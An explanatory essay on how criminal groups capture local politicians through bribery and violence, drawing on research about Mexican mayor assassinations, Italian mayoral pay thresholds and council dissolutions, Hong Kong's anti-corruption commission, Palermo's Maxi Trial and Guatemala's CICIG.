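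The figure depends on an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects where the authorities strike but doesn't otherwise affect the murders. Gutiérrez-Romero and Iturbe needed one because police may make more arrests in places that are already becoming dangerous. They used three. The first combines Chinese immigration in the 1930s, which brought opium growing, with corn prices. The second combines distance to a port with the American price of cocaine, and the third combines mountainous land with the American price of heroin. Without the instruments, the multiplier is 1.06 and could be due to chance. The estimate with the instruments is valid only if drug prices affect mayors solely through arrests. But when cocaine becomes more expensive, a port is worth more to traffickers, and they may fight harder over its mayor even if nobody has been arrested.

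In *From drug trafficking to state capture*, Gutiérrez-Romero (2025) uses an instrumental variable to analyze more than 500 political murders and 156 lethal attacks on politicians' relatives. She concludes that traffickers use violence to influence who runs for office in valuable areas. The attacks on relatives suggest that counting only murdered politicians understates the pressure politicians face.

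### Comparing murders with failed attempts

Lee compared 82 municipalities where gangs killed the mayor with 31 where the mayor escaped an attack unhurt. A comparison with peaceful towns would have confused the effects of the murder with the effects of whatever made the town dangerous. Whether a bullet hits is largely luck, so Lee's two groups should otherwise be similar. They mostly were, though they differed in average schooling and in how many chose their leaders at community meetings instead of through parties.

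Tax collection was about 29 percent lower over the six years after a murder than it would otherwise have been. Federal and state grants that depend partly on local taxes fell by about 11 percent. Spending on basic operations fell by 40 percent, while spending on construction rose by about 18 percent.

The damage seems to come from losing the person in charge. The gap shrank when Lee used comparison towns whose mayors had also been absent. It was largest when the mayor died in the third year of his term, after he had learned the job. The main weakness is the small comparison group. Newspapers are also more likely to miss a failed attack than a murder, so the 31 towns may not be typical.

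It is less clear what the killers gained. Gangs may have received some of the extra construction money, but the accounts Lee used don't name the contractors. An earlier draft, *Organized Crime, Local Politicians, and State Capacity* (Lee 2023), reported that more criminal groups moved in after a murder, but the 2026 version no longer treats gang presence as a likely explanation for the results. A gang that hoped to live off a town's taxes would also have hurt itself by killing the mayor.

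Towns can also lose revenue without a murder. López García, Lee and Figueroa Mansur (2025) found in *The illusion of criminal 'order'* that municipal revenue and spending fell where criminal groups were present, even where a single group dominated and was more likely to keep order.

### What a murder does that a bribe cannot

Bribes can influence officeholders but can't easily determine who gets elected. To do that, a gang can kill candidates or frighten them into withdrawing. The Wilson Center's *Political Violence in Mexico's 2024 Elections* notes that candidates are easier to capture than sitting politicians, who usually have more protection. Gutiérrez-Romero and Iturbe add that killing one candidate takes far fewer resources than frightening a whole town into voting a certain way when the ballot is secret.

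They found that murders had almost no effect on turnout, and *Causes and Electoral Consequences of Political Assassinations* (Gutiérrez-Romero and Iturbe, 2024) reached the same conclusion. But Animal Político, Data Cívica and México Evalúa found lower turnout in municipalities with more attacks in 2018 and 2021. People in dangerous towns may vote less for other reasons, so this doesn't show that the attacks reduced turnout.

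New officials are risky to bribe because nobody knows their price. The political scientists Paul Zachary and William Spaniel tie violence to uncertainty about whether a new politician can be bought. Suppose a favour is worth 30 to a gang, and half of new mayors would do it for 5 while the other half want 20. Offering 20 always works and leaves the gang 10. Offering 5 works half the time and earns 12.5 on average, before the cost of attacking those who refuse. If an attack costs less than 5, the gang does better with the low offer, and half of the new mayors become targets. Once the gang knows a mayor's price, it can offer that amount and avoid an attack.

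Mexican mayors serve three years and could not seek re-election until 2018, so gangs had to co-opt a new mayor after every election. Lee's data fit this, since mayors were in most danger at the beginning and end of their terms. Gangs may also have been trying to influence the next election, which would produce the same pattern.

Gangs also murder officials for breaking deals. According to Gutiérrez-Romero and Iturbe, a mayor earns about $2,800 a month, has few guards and must follow the governor's lead on policing. He may sell protection in good faith and then be unable to stop the army from arresting the people who paid him. Such failures presumably became more common after the old protection arrangements ended. A gang may punish the mayor either way if it can't tell whether he betrayed it.

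Some murders are meant to intimidate other officials. Gangs have hung banners telling governors to stop interfering or more mayors would die. One banner told a mayor to get his police off the streets, adding that "the problem is not with you". In these cases the gang is using the mayor as leverage more than punishing him for betrayal. Trejo and Ley found that each attack made attacks in neighbouring municipalities 41 percent more likely the next year. They interpret this as gangs building territory, which would be easier if nearby mayors were frightened. The dead mayor's replacement is the person most likely to take the warning seriously. He is usually an alternate elected with the mayor, and serves out the term without a new election.

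### Were the victims already tied to a gang?

Many Mexicans explain these murders by saying "they kill each other", meaning that the victim worked for one gang and another gang killed him. If they are right, most of the murders in the data were part of wars between gangs that had already co-opted the politicians.

Lee found that murders of mayors were more common where more criminal groups were present, but not where ordinary homicide was higher. Blume, a political scientist, also found a strong link between assassinations and the splintering of gangs. Former mayors are the largest group of victims in Gutiérrez-Romero and Iturbe's data, and on average they died seven years after leaving office, when they no longer controlled a town hall. According to intelligence reports, some had gone into business with criminals. But about 43 percent of the former mayors had businesses or professions, and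 gangs also extort and kill businessmen who have never worked with them.

According to leaked army documents, 29 of the newly elected mayors in a military zone of 96 municipalities in Michoacán, about 30 percent, had ties to traffickers. If ties made no difference to a mayor's safety, about 30 percent of murdered mayors there would have them anyway, so a few victims with ties don't show that ties lead to murder. Researchers would need to know whether the share is higher among murdered mayors, but Animal Político, Data Cívica and México Evalúa say they can't judge whether the victims in their database had colluded with criminals.

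*Violent Elections in Mexico*, published by the British security think tank RUSI, objects that the phrase treats innocent candidates as criminals. It cites figures in which 24 percent of victims blamed political rivals, 5 percent blamed criminal groups and 71 percent did not know who was responsible. These victims survived, and many had only received threats, so their answers may not apply to the murders. RUSI adds that Oaxaca has a lot of electoral violence without being a drug-trafficking hotspot. Oaxaca also has the most murders in Gutiérrez-Romero and Iturbe's data, with 71, but it contains 570 of Mexico's roughly 2,470 municipalities and therefore has far more mayors than any other state.

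Officials have a reason to call a murdered mayor corrupt, because it makes an unsolved case less embarrassing. Manzo had publicly opposed the cartels, and his murder is hard to reconcile with the idea that gangs kill only politicians allied with their rivals.

Some victims probably worked for a gang. A gang without gunmen might have bribed the same mayors, but it could not have protected them from an armed rival or punished that rival for killing them.

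## Natural experiments in Italian towns

Italian pay rules offer a better test than Mexico's murder records of whether gangs attack the politicians they have failed to bribe. Nobody records failed bribes, so the murder records can't answer the question. In Italy, a mayor's salary depends on his town's population at the last census, so a mayor with 5,050 residents earns more than one with 4,950, even though the towns are similar. This is a natural experiment, a real situation in which a rule sorts similar cases into groups almost at random.

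### A pay rise at 5,000 residents

A mayor's monthly pay rose by 28.6 percent, from €1,953 to €2,511, at a threshold of 5,000 residents. Pay for members of his cabinet, who run departments such as public works, rose from about €390 to €1,256. *Plata y Plomo* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2023) compares towns just above and below this threshold after the 2011 census, which fixed salaries for the next ten years. In the model of Dal Bó and colleagues, a better-paid official has more to lose from a scandal, so a group that wants a favour would have to pay him more or threaten him more.

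The civic organization Avviso Pubblico collects news of threats and attacks against Italian officials. Its latest yearly report, *Amministratori sotto tiro* (2026), counts 309 for 2025, the fewest in 16 years. Pulejo and Querubín used the reports for 2014 to 2020. They left out cases in which ordinary citizens had insulted or hit an official over some complaint, and kept 2,464 that they attributed to criminals. Nearly half were threats, and most of the others damaged property. In December 2016, for example, somebody set fire to the car of the cabinet member for public works in Crosia, Calabria, outside his house. Only one was a murder. Angry neighbours may still have carried out a few of these attacks, since arsonists rarely identify themselves.

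In the published version of the study, cabinets just above the line were 6.3 percentage points more likely to suffer at least one attack, according to the American Economic Association's *Curbing the influence of criminals on public officials* (2026). Judging by the variation in the data, attackers targeted only about 5 percent of cabinets just below the line, so the risk roughly doubled. The increase amounts to about one extra attack for every seven or eight towns over seven years.

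Several checks suggest that pay was the reason. Ordinary councillors earn €18 a session on both sides of the line, and attacks on them did not increase above it. Angry citizens didn't attack better-paid cabinets more often either, so those cabinets were probably not just less popular. Pulejo and Querubín found that the increase came mainly from Calabria, Campania and Sicily, where the mafias originated. The estimate for the rest of Italy was a fifth as large and could be due to chance, though the southern estimate is based on fewer than 200 towns.

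Other rules also change at 5,000 residents. Towns above that size must have more experienced auditors, who might catch corruption whatever the mayor earns. Attacks were already somewhat more common in these towns before the new auditors took office, which suggests that the auditors don't fully explain the difference, but this evidence is weak because only about 30 percent of the attacks happened that early.

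Cabinet members got a larger raise than mayors, even in euros, yet attacks on them rose by only about 2 points, which could be chance, while attacks on mayors rose by about 5. Pulejo and Querubín think criminals concentrate on the person with the most power, which is plausible. If they are right, the size of an official's raise does not predict how much more danger the official faces.

### Cleaner contracts

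To see whether better-paid cabinets were also less corrupt, Pulejo and Querubín looked for signs of favouritism in more than 500,000 public contracts from 2013 to 2020. An official who wanted to steer a contract could set its value just below €40,000, so that he could award it without competition, or just below €150,000, so that the police did not have to screen bidders for mafia links. He could also invite few firms to bid, or let the winner subcontract the work, perhaps to the firm he had meant to favour.

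Better-paid cabinets set fewer contract values just below the thresholds and invited about a fifth more firms to bid. The share of their contracts that used subcontractors was about 4 percentage points lower. These differences appeared in public works, where mafia firms are concentrated, and mostly not in purchases of goods and services.

For public works, however, nearly all of the change in contract values came at the €40,000 threshold. At €150,000, where the mafia checks begin, better-paid cabinets set values just below the threshold as often as other cabinets did. The study is therefore better evidence that higher pay reduced favouritism in general than that it kept out mafia firms.

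### The same mayors, behaving differently

Higher pay could reduce corruption in town halls by attracting more honest candidates, by making mayors keener to be re-elected, or by making bribes less worth the risk. Pulejo and Querubín compared 16 characteristics of mayors elected above and below the pay threshold, including age, education and occupation. The only difference was that fewer mayors above the threshold had the support of right-wing parties, but right-wing mayors did not suffer fewer attacks than others. The comparison did not include honesty, which cannot be measured directly.

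Re-election doesn't seem to be the reason either. Most mayors in these towns can serve only two terms in a row, and those who could not run again behaved much like those in their first term.

The most direct test followed mayors who were already in office in 2011. Before the pay change, the mayors above the line were no cleaner than the others. Afterwards they set fewer contract values just below the thresholds. They also seem to have invited more firms, though that estimate is less certain, and their use of subcontractors did not clearly change. Until 2013 the towns above the line also had tighter spending limits, which may account for part of the difference.

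The raise gave a mayor about €6,700 more a year, while bribes in proven cases of Italian procurement corruption were typically €2,000 to €3,000, so it could plausibly have changed behaviour. A larger raise may also change who runs. Nocito found that a later reform, which increased local politicians' pay substantially, brought in more first-time candidates.

### Why the effect fades

Pulejo and Querubín report that both effects, the extra attacks and the cleaner contracts, subside after three years. Attackers tend to strike early in a mayor's term, and cabinets in their first term faced about twice the risk of attack of those in their second (9.2 against 4.9 percent). They interpret the early attacks as a signal to new officials about the consequences of refusing.

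The contracts did not stay clean, so it is more likely that some of the better-paid mayors gave in than that criminals gave up on them. But outgoing cabinets award few contracts in the last year of a term, so criminals have less to fight over and there is less data to study.

A group that could not burn cars would have had no such way to win back a mayor who had become too expensive.

### How Italy dissolves a council

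Since 1991 the Italian government has also been able to remove an entire council if the mafia has influence over it. Di Cataldo and Mastrorocco describe the steps in *Organized Crime, Captured Politicians, and the Allocation of Public Resources*. Police or magistrates warn the prefect, the central government's representative in the province, who sends in a commission made up of a deputy prefect and officers from the national police forces. The commission has up to three months to investigate, and the prefect then has 45 days to send its report to the interior minister. The cabinet decides whether to remove the council, and the president of the republic signs the decree.

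The commission needs evidence of direct or indirect links between local politicians and organized crime that compromise the council's work, but it doesn't need to prove a crime. *Organized Crime and Economic Growth* (Fenizia and Saggio, 2023) gives the example of Bovalino, where the government dissolved the council in 2014. Part of the evidence was that a mafia boss had been a guest of honour at the wedding of a politician's close relative. Between 2010 and 2016, 69 of 97 investigations ended in dissolution.

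Commissioners, who are career civil servants from elsewhere, then run the town until new elections. Fenizia and Saggio put the term at 24 to 36 months and say commissioners have full powers. Di Cataldo and Mastrorocco put it at 12 to 30 months and say commissioners can handle only routine business. In practice, commissioners freeze new investment while they review contracts, permits and business licences, and they revoke any obtained illegally or through mafia connections. They also train the town's employees and try to win over residents, for instance with free job training.

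By March 31, 2026, there had been 404 dissolutions of towns and other local bodies, according to Avviso Pubblico's *AST 2025 Sintesi per la stampa* (2026). That is about one a month since the law took effect. Of the 327 dissolutions by 2020, all but 34 were in Calabria, Campania and Sicily.

### What infiltrated councils did with money

In about 27 percent of the cases that Di Cataldo and Mastrorocco examined, an elected official belonged to a criminal group. In Nardodipace, Calabria, the son of the local mafioso had been deputy mayor and then a councillor. More often the group had an ally on the council. Before the election, the mayor of Gricignano di Aversa, near Naples, had promised a clan financial benefits in return for votes. Threats were a less common reason for dissolving a council, but investigators found that criminals had repeatedly intimidated councillors in Africo, Calabria.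 This suggests that clans could infiltrate most councils without much open intimidation, though all these clans were capable of it.

Di Cataldo and Mastrorocco studied town budgets in the three southern regions from 1998 to 2016. They treated a council as infiltrated from its election until its dissolution, so Casoria, near Naples, counts as infiltrated from the 2002 election to the end of 2005. They compared 124 such towns with the same towns in earlier years and with towns whose councils had never been dissolved.

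Infiltrated councils did not spend more in total, but they raised the share of investment that went to construction and waste management by about 14 percent and seem to have cut investment in transport and lighting. The share of forecast waste tax they collected also fell by about 20 percent. Rubbish collection did not improve despite the extra money, which may be one reason residents were less willing to pay.

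The pattern remains after excluding towns whose investigations began with spending or taxes. This makes it less likely that the pattern arose only because investigators picked towns whose accounts looked odd.

### After the commissioners left

Fenizia and Saggio asked whether dissolving a council helps the local economy. They matched 211 dissolutions to similar towns in other regions, because a dissolution may affect nearby towns, and followed both groups for nine years.

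| Outcome nine years later | Difference from matched towns |
|---|---|
| Private-sector employment | +16.9% |
| Number of firms | +9.4% |
| Industrial property prices | +15% |
| Average wages | −4.6% |

Average wages fell because many of the new workers were young people in low-paid jobs, not because existing workers earned less. Some of the new jobs may have been existing ones that employers stopped hiding from the tax authorities, but this would not have raised factory prices. The gains began in the third year, by which time most towns had elected a new council. They were smaller and less certain when Fenizia and Saggio used comparison towns from the same region, partly because fewer towns had a match.

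Better management by the commissioners explains little of the benefit of dissolving a council. Italian governments also send commissioners to replace councils dismissed for reasons unrelated to the mafia, and Fenizia and Saggio calculate that those cases produced only about a fifth of the benefit. The central government didn't send the dissolved towns more money either. But the towns then elected different people. New officials were 13 percentage points more likely to be first-time politicians, and they were also younger, better educated and more often women. New firms appeared mainly in sectors with a high risk of mafia infiltration, such as construction and waste disposal, while firms that had won contracts from the old council tended to shrink.

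Towns that re-elected more of the old politicians had no significant gain. This fits Fenizia and Saggio's conclusion that dissolution works by weakening the mafia, but it is weaker evidence than the main comparison because those towns may have had worse prospects anyway.

They also cite work by Baraldi and colleagues, who found that mafia violence fell after dissolutions, even in neighbouring towns. Fenizia and Saggio suggest that the mafia now considers open conflict with the central government bad for business. This may explain why a pay rise for mayors led to more attacks while the removal of a whole council did not. An attack on commissioners sent from Rome would presumably bring in far more police than the burning of a local mayor's car.

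### Clerks and voters

A clan that controls the mayor still needs town employees to process its permits and payments. In *Political Capture and Bureaucratic Behavior*, Carreri, Cipullo and colleagues (2026) compared towns whose councils had been dissolved with others at similar risk of infiltration. They found that career officials performed much better after the captured politicians were removed. They argue, partly from investigators' reports, that these officials had performed badly because they were resisting the politicians, in which case their slow work limited the damage.

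But a clerk who obstructs a crooked mayor is hard to tell from one who is merely idle. In *Shake It Off*, a 2025 conference paper, Carreri and colleagues measured the improvement as faster payments and better attendance at work, and attributed part of it to staff turnover. If new staff account for some of the improvement, the old staff can't all have been holding back on principle. The official reports Fenizia and Saggio read also describe employees as often poorly qualified and occasionally uncooperative with the commissioners.

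Pulejo (2026), in *Criminal Capture and The Reallocation of Political Participation*, found that after the public learned of collusion between officials and the mafia, turnout fell modestly but many more people took part in anti-mafia organizations' activities. In a survey experiment, people told how common collusion is worried more about organized crime and had less confidence that the state would fight it. Albertini and Ghisletta (2025), in *Trust Issues*, estimate that dissolutions lowered turnout in national, regional and provincial elections by about 2 percentage points, and that the drop lasted.

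This seems to conflict with Fenizia and Saggio's view that dissolutions increase trust in local institutions. Both could be right if residents came to trust their new council but lost trust in politicians elsewhere. However, neither turnout nor the number of firms measures trust directly.

### Objections to dissolution

Studies of dissolved town councils cover only the mafias that got caught. Di Cataldo and Mastrorocco admit that they may be measuring "low-skilled" organizations. A clan that steers one contract a year through a respectable mayor may never be investigated, and its town would then count as clean in the comparison. This should make the estimated effects too small, but it also means nobody knows whether dissolution would work against better-hidden groups.

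A dissolution also overrides an election without a criminal conviction, and it removes everyone on the council, including members who had nothing to do with the mafia. But waiting for trials could leave a clan in charge of the town's contracts for years. Fenizia and Saggio cite research showing that governments are not more likely to dissolve councils run by the opposition. The number of dissolutions does depend on who governs in Rome, however. It jumped in 2012, after Mario Monti replaced Silvio Berlusconi as prime minister, and the mafia is unlikely to have suddenly infiltrated more towns. Dissolutions can also be mistaken. Avviso Pubblico's *La linea della palma* (2023) includes the case of Guardavalle, whose dissolution was annulled.

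Many dissolutions don't last. Avviso Pubblico's *Dossier sintesi per la stampa* (2023) counts 383 decrees up to September 2023, which involved only 286 different bodies:

| Times dissolved | Local bodies | Decrees |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 210 | 210 |
| Twice | 56 | 112 |
| Three times | 19 | 57 |
| Four times | 1 | 4 |

More than a quarter of these towns had their councils dissolved at least twice. Scilla, in Calabria, lost its council twice in five years, and Nettuno, on the coast south of Rome, lost its council twice, 17 years apart. Intimidation also persists. Of the 309 threats and attacks in 2025, 15 percent were in towns whose councils the government had dissolved at some point, although such towns make up about 3.5 percent of Italy's municipalities.

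An essay in a dossier from Avviso Pubblico (2025) argues that even an ordinary mayor needs two full terms, or ten years, to make a clear difference to a town, and that the interests and ways of winning votes that support a clan are even harder to change. Commissioners have two or three years, and the clan's relatives and employees can still vote when the commissioners leave.

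## Three institutions that prosecuted corrupt networks

Hong Kong's anti-corruption commission, the anti-mafia magistrates of Palermo and a UN-backed commission in Guatemala all won convictions for some years, often when the likely witnesses were taking the network's money or afraid of it. They had to prove crimes, whereas the Italian government can dissolve a town council without proving that any member committed one. Comparing each place before and after the institution was created gives fairly weak evidence of what the institution achieved, because governments tend to create such bodies during a crisis, when much else is changing.

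### Hong Kong's police syndicates

In June 1973 Peter Godber, a chief superintendent in the Hong Kong police, was facing arrest. Investigators had found bank deposits worth about five times his total earnings from 20 years' service. He used his police pass to get round immigration control and escaped to London. People protested in the streets, and Murray MacLehose, governor of what was then a British colony, asked a judge to find out how Godber had got away and why the bribery law wasn't working.

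*Second Report of the Commission of Inquiry under Sir Alastair Blair-Kerr* (Blair-Kerr, 1973) reports that syndicates of policemen collected regular payments from gambling dens, brothels and the drivers of illegal taxis. The money went through a middleman known as "the caterer", so the officers seldom touched it. Drivers who refused to pay received repeated summonses for petty traffic offences, and some collectors hinted at violence by triads, Hong Kong's criminal gangs. Officers who took bribes on their own risked trouble from the syndicate.

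A recruit to the Hong Kong police might find money in his desk. If he failed to report it, he was afraid to report anything later. People compared the system to a bus. An officer could get on, or run alongside and keep quiet, but he should never stand in front of it. New York policemen also relied on shared guilt to keep colleagues silent, but nobody there described gangsters backing the collectors.

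Most of this is hearsay. Blair-Kerr held no public hearings on these questions, relied on letters, files and private conversations, and chose to assume there was a great deal of truth in what the public believed. His explanation of why prosecutions failed is better supported, because he had read the case files. Both parties to a bribe are usually satisfied with it, so neither wants to testify. In his hypothetical example, a factory inspector takes $500 a month to overlook forbidden cloth (all sums here are in Hong Kong dollars). If his superior finds the cloth, the inspector apologizes for his carelessness and quietly returns that month's $500.

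A law that took effect in 1971 was meant to get round this silence by making it a crime for an official to have wealth he could not explain. But it covered only wealth that he controlled himself. Prosecutors could not charge one junior official who earned about $1,600 a month, although his wife, mistress and mother had acquired almost $358,000 within about two years, more than nine times his pay for that period. His mother said she had made $200,000 by smuggling during the Japanese occupation and kept it in a box under her bed for over 20 years.

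The police investigated corruption through their own office, with poor results. In 1972 it referred 91 officials for possible discipline, and the government dismissed four. Blair-Kerr still found many of the arguments for an independent agency unconvincing, because a witness would face the same cross-examination and reprisals whoever took his statement. In 1961 an advisory committee had appealed for complaints for 11 months and received 28, while the police received 422. But most of the people and organizations Blair-Kerr consulted wanted a separate body. MacLehose agreed, arguing that the public would trust a unit with no ties to the police, according to Gwulo's *Sir Murray Maclehose and the end of fragrant grease*, an article on a local history site.

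### The commission and the police revolt

The Independent Commission Against Corruption (ICAC) opened in February 1974. Its commissioner answered directly to the governor, and its staff were outside the civil service. One branch investigated cases. A second studied how government departments worked and recommended changes that would give officials fewer chances to ask for bribes. A third tried to persuade the public that corruption was neither normal nor inevitable. *Annual Report on the Activities, Independent Commission Against Corruption for 1979* (Luddington, 1980) lists 568 staff in the first branch, 59 in the second and 212 in the third, so about a quarter of them worked on public education.

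The commission first had to get Godber back from England, which had no offence of unexplained wealth. Hong Kong could not extradite him on that charge, so it had to prove a bribe. Ernest Hunt, a police superintendent already in prison for corruption, offered to help in return for a shorter sentence. Godber came back in 1975, and a court sentenced him to four years for taking $25,000 to help another officer get command of a police division.

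Investigators broke other syndicates in much the same way, by finding someone who no longer benefited from staying silent. In August 1976 the police arrested a drug ring around the Yau Ma Tei fruit market and seized its records of bribes. Two months later three of the suspects asked to meet the commission and offered to expose the officers they had paid, according to the ICAC's own chronology. The inquiry grew to involve 262 people. Between its creation and October 1977, the commission arrested 260 police officers, according to figures quoted in the magazine For A Change.

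On October 28, 1977, serving and retired policemen stormed the commission's headquarters, smashed doors and windows, and beat up five staff (Peters, *The ICAC*). The governor, MacLehose, seriously considered calling out British troops. His security committee feared that the police might stop working altogether, according to *Disturbances by police in Hong Kong* (1977), a file from Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office. On November 5 MacLehose announced that the commission would not pursue offences committed before January 1, 1977, unless the case was already under way, the suspect had left Hong Kong or the crime was especially "heinous". Two days later the legislature gave the police commissioner power to dismiss officers summarily.

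The official justification for the amnesty was that no major syndicates remained in the police, according to a briefing in the same FCO file. The government had reason to want to believe this, because there had been a riot a week earlier. The amnesty covered 55 of the 262 people in the fruit market case, and it showed that policemen could win concessions by force. But MacLehose refused to extend it, and FCO's *Police corruption* (1978) reports that his refusal won massive public support. In 1978 prosecutors charged 26 police and customs officers over the fruit market.

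The amnesty may also have weakened the syndicates' hold on their members. Before November 1977, an officer who had taken money in 1975 could not easily report a colleague, because he risked prison himself. The amnesty generally removed that risk, but nobody has measured how many officers then reported colleagues.

### What the complaints show

Complaints to the commission fell sharply after the amnesty and then recovered.

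| | 1977 | 1978 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption reports | 1,700 | 1,234 | 1,665 |
| Reports about the police | 729 | 487 | 635 |
| Share of all reports made anonymously | 49% | 45% | 42% |

The number of complaints is an ambiguous measure of corruption because it also rises when people become more willing to report it. Reports tripled in the commission's first two years, though corruption surely did not triple. The share of complaints made anonymously is a better measure of people's fear of reporting. It was about 64 percent in 1972, when the police handled complaints, and it kept falling even in the year the total dropped.

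Attitudes changed too, though more slowly than the commission's reputation suggests. *Do Higher Civil Servant Salaries Limit Corruption?* (Bris, Caballero and Stouraitis, 2025) reports that 84 percent of people surveyed in 1977 considered corruption very common, compared with about 25 percent in 2020. The surveys began three years after the commission did, so they don't show what people thought before it existed. Sources also disagree on how many people would report a bribe. Bris and colleagues put the share at about 30 percent in 1988, whereas *Socially embedded anti-corruption governance* (2017) says it has been between 70 and 80 percent for decades. Different wording may explain the gap, but the trend is still hard to trust.

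*Corruption by Design* (Manion, 2009) treats Hong Kong as the best example of a successful change from widespread corruption to clean government. Manion argues that once bribery is commonplace, people face different incentives to pay or take bribes. A driver who expects every policeman to want money will offer it, and a policeman who expects his colleagues to take it has little reason to refuse. Prosecutions would therefore achieve more if they also convinced people that others were going to stop.

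Other things had also changed. The 1971 law had already given prosecutors stronger powers, and Hong Kong was getting richer. From 1974 the government also used surveys of private salaries to help set civil service pay. Comparing departments between 1974 and 2019, Bris and colleagues found that a 10 percent rise in average pay was followed one to three years later by 2 percent fewer corruption prosecutions and 10 to 18 percent fewer convictions. The relationship did not hold around Hong Kong's return to China in 1997, when people were unsure whether strict enforcement would continue. Higher pay therefore seems to have helped when officials expected to lose their jobs if caught, which fits the idea that the commission mattered.

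According to *It takes a whole society* (Johnston 2022), a similar commission without such broad public support would usually accomplish little. Hong Kong's commission also needed a governor who would risk a fight with his own police. MacLehose did not depend on Hong Kong's voters or the police for his post. But an article summarized in *Featured Publications* argues that his resolve wavered and that he had considered reining in the commission before the revolt.

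### Why mafia trials kept collapsing

Witnesses against the Sicilian mafia had much more reason to be afraid, and they commonly withdrew their statements. In 1969 a court in Bari acquitted the leaders of the Corleone mafia, including Totò Riina, of a series of murders after receiving a threatening letter. Sicilian prosecutors also tried one killing at a time, as if each were a local quarrel, and many judges doubted that a single organization called Cosa Nostra existed.

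When trial courts did convict, higher courts often overturned the verdicts. Much of this happened in one section of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest appeal court, under Judge Corrado Carnevale, whom newspapers called "the sentence killer". He quashed many mafia convictions, often on procedural grounds. A lower court later convicted him of aiding the mafia, but the Court of Cassation acquitted him in 2002, so he may simply have applied the rules very strictly. Whatever his motive, mafiosi had less reason to break their silence because they could expect to be free again in a few years.

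In 1982 Italy's parliament made belonging to a mafia a crime in itself, but only after the mafia had murdered Pio La Torre, a Communist politician who had proposed the change, and Carlo Alberto dalla Chiesa, the general sent to Palermo to fight the mafia. Prosecutors no longer had to tie every member to a particular murder, and courts could seize mafiosi's property.

In July 1983 a car bomb killed Rocco Chinnici, who ran the office of investigating magistrates in Palermo. At that time, investigating magistrates in Italy gathered the evidence and decided whether a case should go to trial. Chinnici's successor, Antonino Caponnetto, formed a small pool of magistrates, including Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino, who worked only on the mafia and shared everything they learned. If the mafia killed one of them, the others could carry on with the case. In Dal Bó and colleagues' model, a murder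 would still use up the group's resources but would gain it less.

### Buscetta and the bank records

Falcone began following money in 1980, in a case about heroin sold to the United States. He asked banks for records of foreign currency exchanges and traced cheques between people who claimed not to know each other. To clear himself, a recipient had to explain why he had received the cheque. The mafia could frighten a witness into changing his story, but the cheques were already in the magistrates' files.

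Investigators could link people through bank records, but the records did not show what the links meant. Tommaso Buscetta, a veteran mafioso extradited from Brazil in July 1984, explained to Falcone that Cosa Nostra consisted of families with fixed territories under a governing body, the Commission, and that no important murder took place without its approval. His account allowed prosecutors to charge the bosses with killings they had ordered or authorized but not carried out.

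Buscetta talked because the mafia's violence had removed most of his reasons to stay silent. Riina's faction had won a war inside Cosa Nostra in the early 1980s and killed two of Buscetta's sons, a brother and other relatives. Salvatore Contorno, another mafioso from the losing side, followed his example. Fear had kept members silent for decades, but Riina's men had used so much violence that some were safer with the state. Buscetta was also a biased witness because he was accusing the people who had destroyed his family, which is why the bank records and other people's accounts mattered so much.

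The magistrates finished their indictment of 475 people in November 1985. Falcone and Borsellino wrote part of it on the prison island of Asinara, where the authorities had moved them and their families for safety. The Maxi Trial opened in February 1986 in a fortified courtroom beside Palermo's prison. In December 1987 the court convicted 342 defendants, sentenced 19 of them to life in prison, and acquitted 114.

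### From the courtroom to the bombs

The pool did not last long after the verdict. Caponnetto retired, and in January 1988 the council that governs Italy's judges chose Antonino Meli, an older magistrate with little experience of mafia cases, over Falcone as his successor. Meli spread mafia inquiries across the whole office, which ended the pool's specialization. Later that year gunmen killed Antonino Saetta, a judge who had recently presided over the conviction of three mafia killers on appeal. In 1990 a Palermo appeal court cut the number of life sentences from 19 to 12 and refused to hold every member of the Commission responsible for every major murder.

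Politicians then did several things that the magistrates could not do themselves. Falcone took a senior post at the justice ministry in 1991. A government decree sent back to prison defendants who had been released because their cases were taking too long, and new legislation protected mafiosi who testified. The president of the Court of Cassation also changed how cases were assigned, so Carnevale did not preside over the Maxi Trial appeal. In August 1991 gunmen in Calabria killed Antonino Scopelliti, the prosecutor who was preparing to argue the case before the court.

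On January 30, 1992, the Court of Cassation upheld the convictions, accepted Buscetta's account of the Commission and reversed many of the appeal court's concessions. Cosa Nostra killed the politician Salvo Lima that March. On May 23 a bomb under the motorway from Palermo's airport killed Falcone, his wife, who was also a magistrate, and three bodyguards. A car bomb killed Borsellino and five bodyguards on July 19.

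The killings were partly revenge, but the bosses also hoped to force the state to negotiate, as Escobar had done over extradition. For a while the killings had the opposite effect. The government sent thousands of soldiers to Sicily and put mafia bosses under a prison regime that cut off most outside contact. Police caught Riina in January 1993, and hundreds of mafiosi turned state's witness over the next few years. Bombs in Florence, Milan and Rome killed ten people in 1993. Then Cosa Nostra's new leaders stopped attacking the state openly and returned to discreet extortion and contracts.

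The magistrates deserve only part of the credit. The mafia war had produced the witnesses, and a major bribery scandal, unrelated to the Maxi Trial, was destroying the Christian Democrats in the same years. The end of the Cold War had also made Italians less worried about keeping the Communists out of power. The trial did more to break the silence inside Cosa Nostra than to expose the politicians who had protected it. Buscetta refused to discuss politicians with Falcone in 1984 because he thought nobody would believe him, and he talked about them only after Falcone's death.

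### Guatemala's borrowed prosecutors

After Guatemala's civil war ended in 1996, officers and death squads from the army's campaign against the guerrillas moved into organized crime and kept their influence over the police and the courts. Human rights groups asked for international help. *Against the Odds*, a history of the project, recounts that Guatemala's congress and constitutional court rejected the first proposal, partly because it would have let foreigners prosecute. In 2007, policemen murdered three visiting Salvadoran politicians, and gunmen then killed the suspects in prison. Congress accepted a weaker version of the proposal later that year.

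A foreign commissioner appointed by the UN led the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG), and foreign donors funded it. CICIG could investigate, join Guatemalan prosecutors in court as a supporting party, propose laws and request the dismissal of officials who obstructed it. It could not bring charges on its own, and it worked under Guatemalan law before Guatemalan judges. Its mandate lasted two years at a time.

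The commission's investigators had an advantage over local ones because their careers and most of their families were outside the country. They also had technical skill, which they used in the case of Rodrigo Rosenberg, a lawyer who was shot dead in 2009 after recording a video in which he blamed President Álvaro Colom for his coming murder. The video nearly brought down the government. The commission used phone records and other evidence to show that Rosenberg had arranged his own killing. In a case like this, an outside investigator may be the only person both sides will believe.

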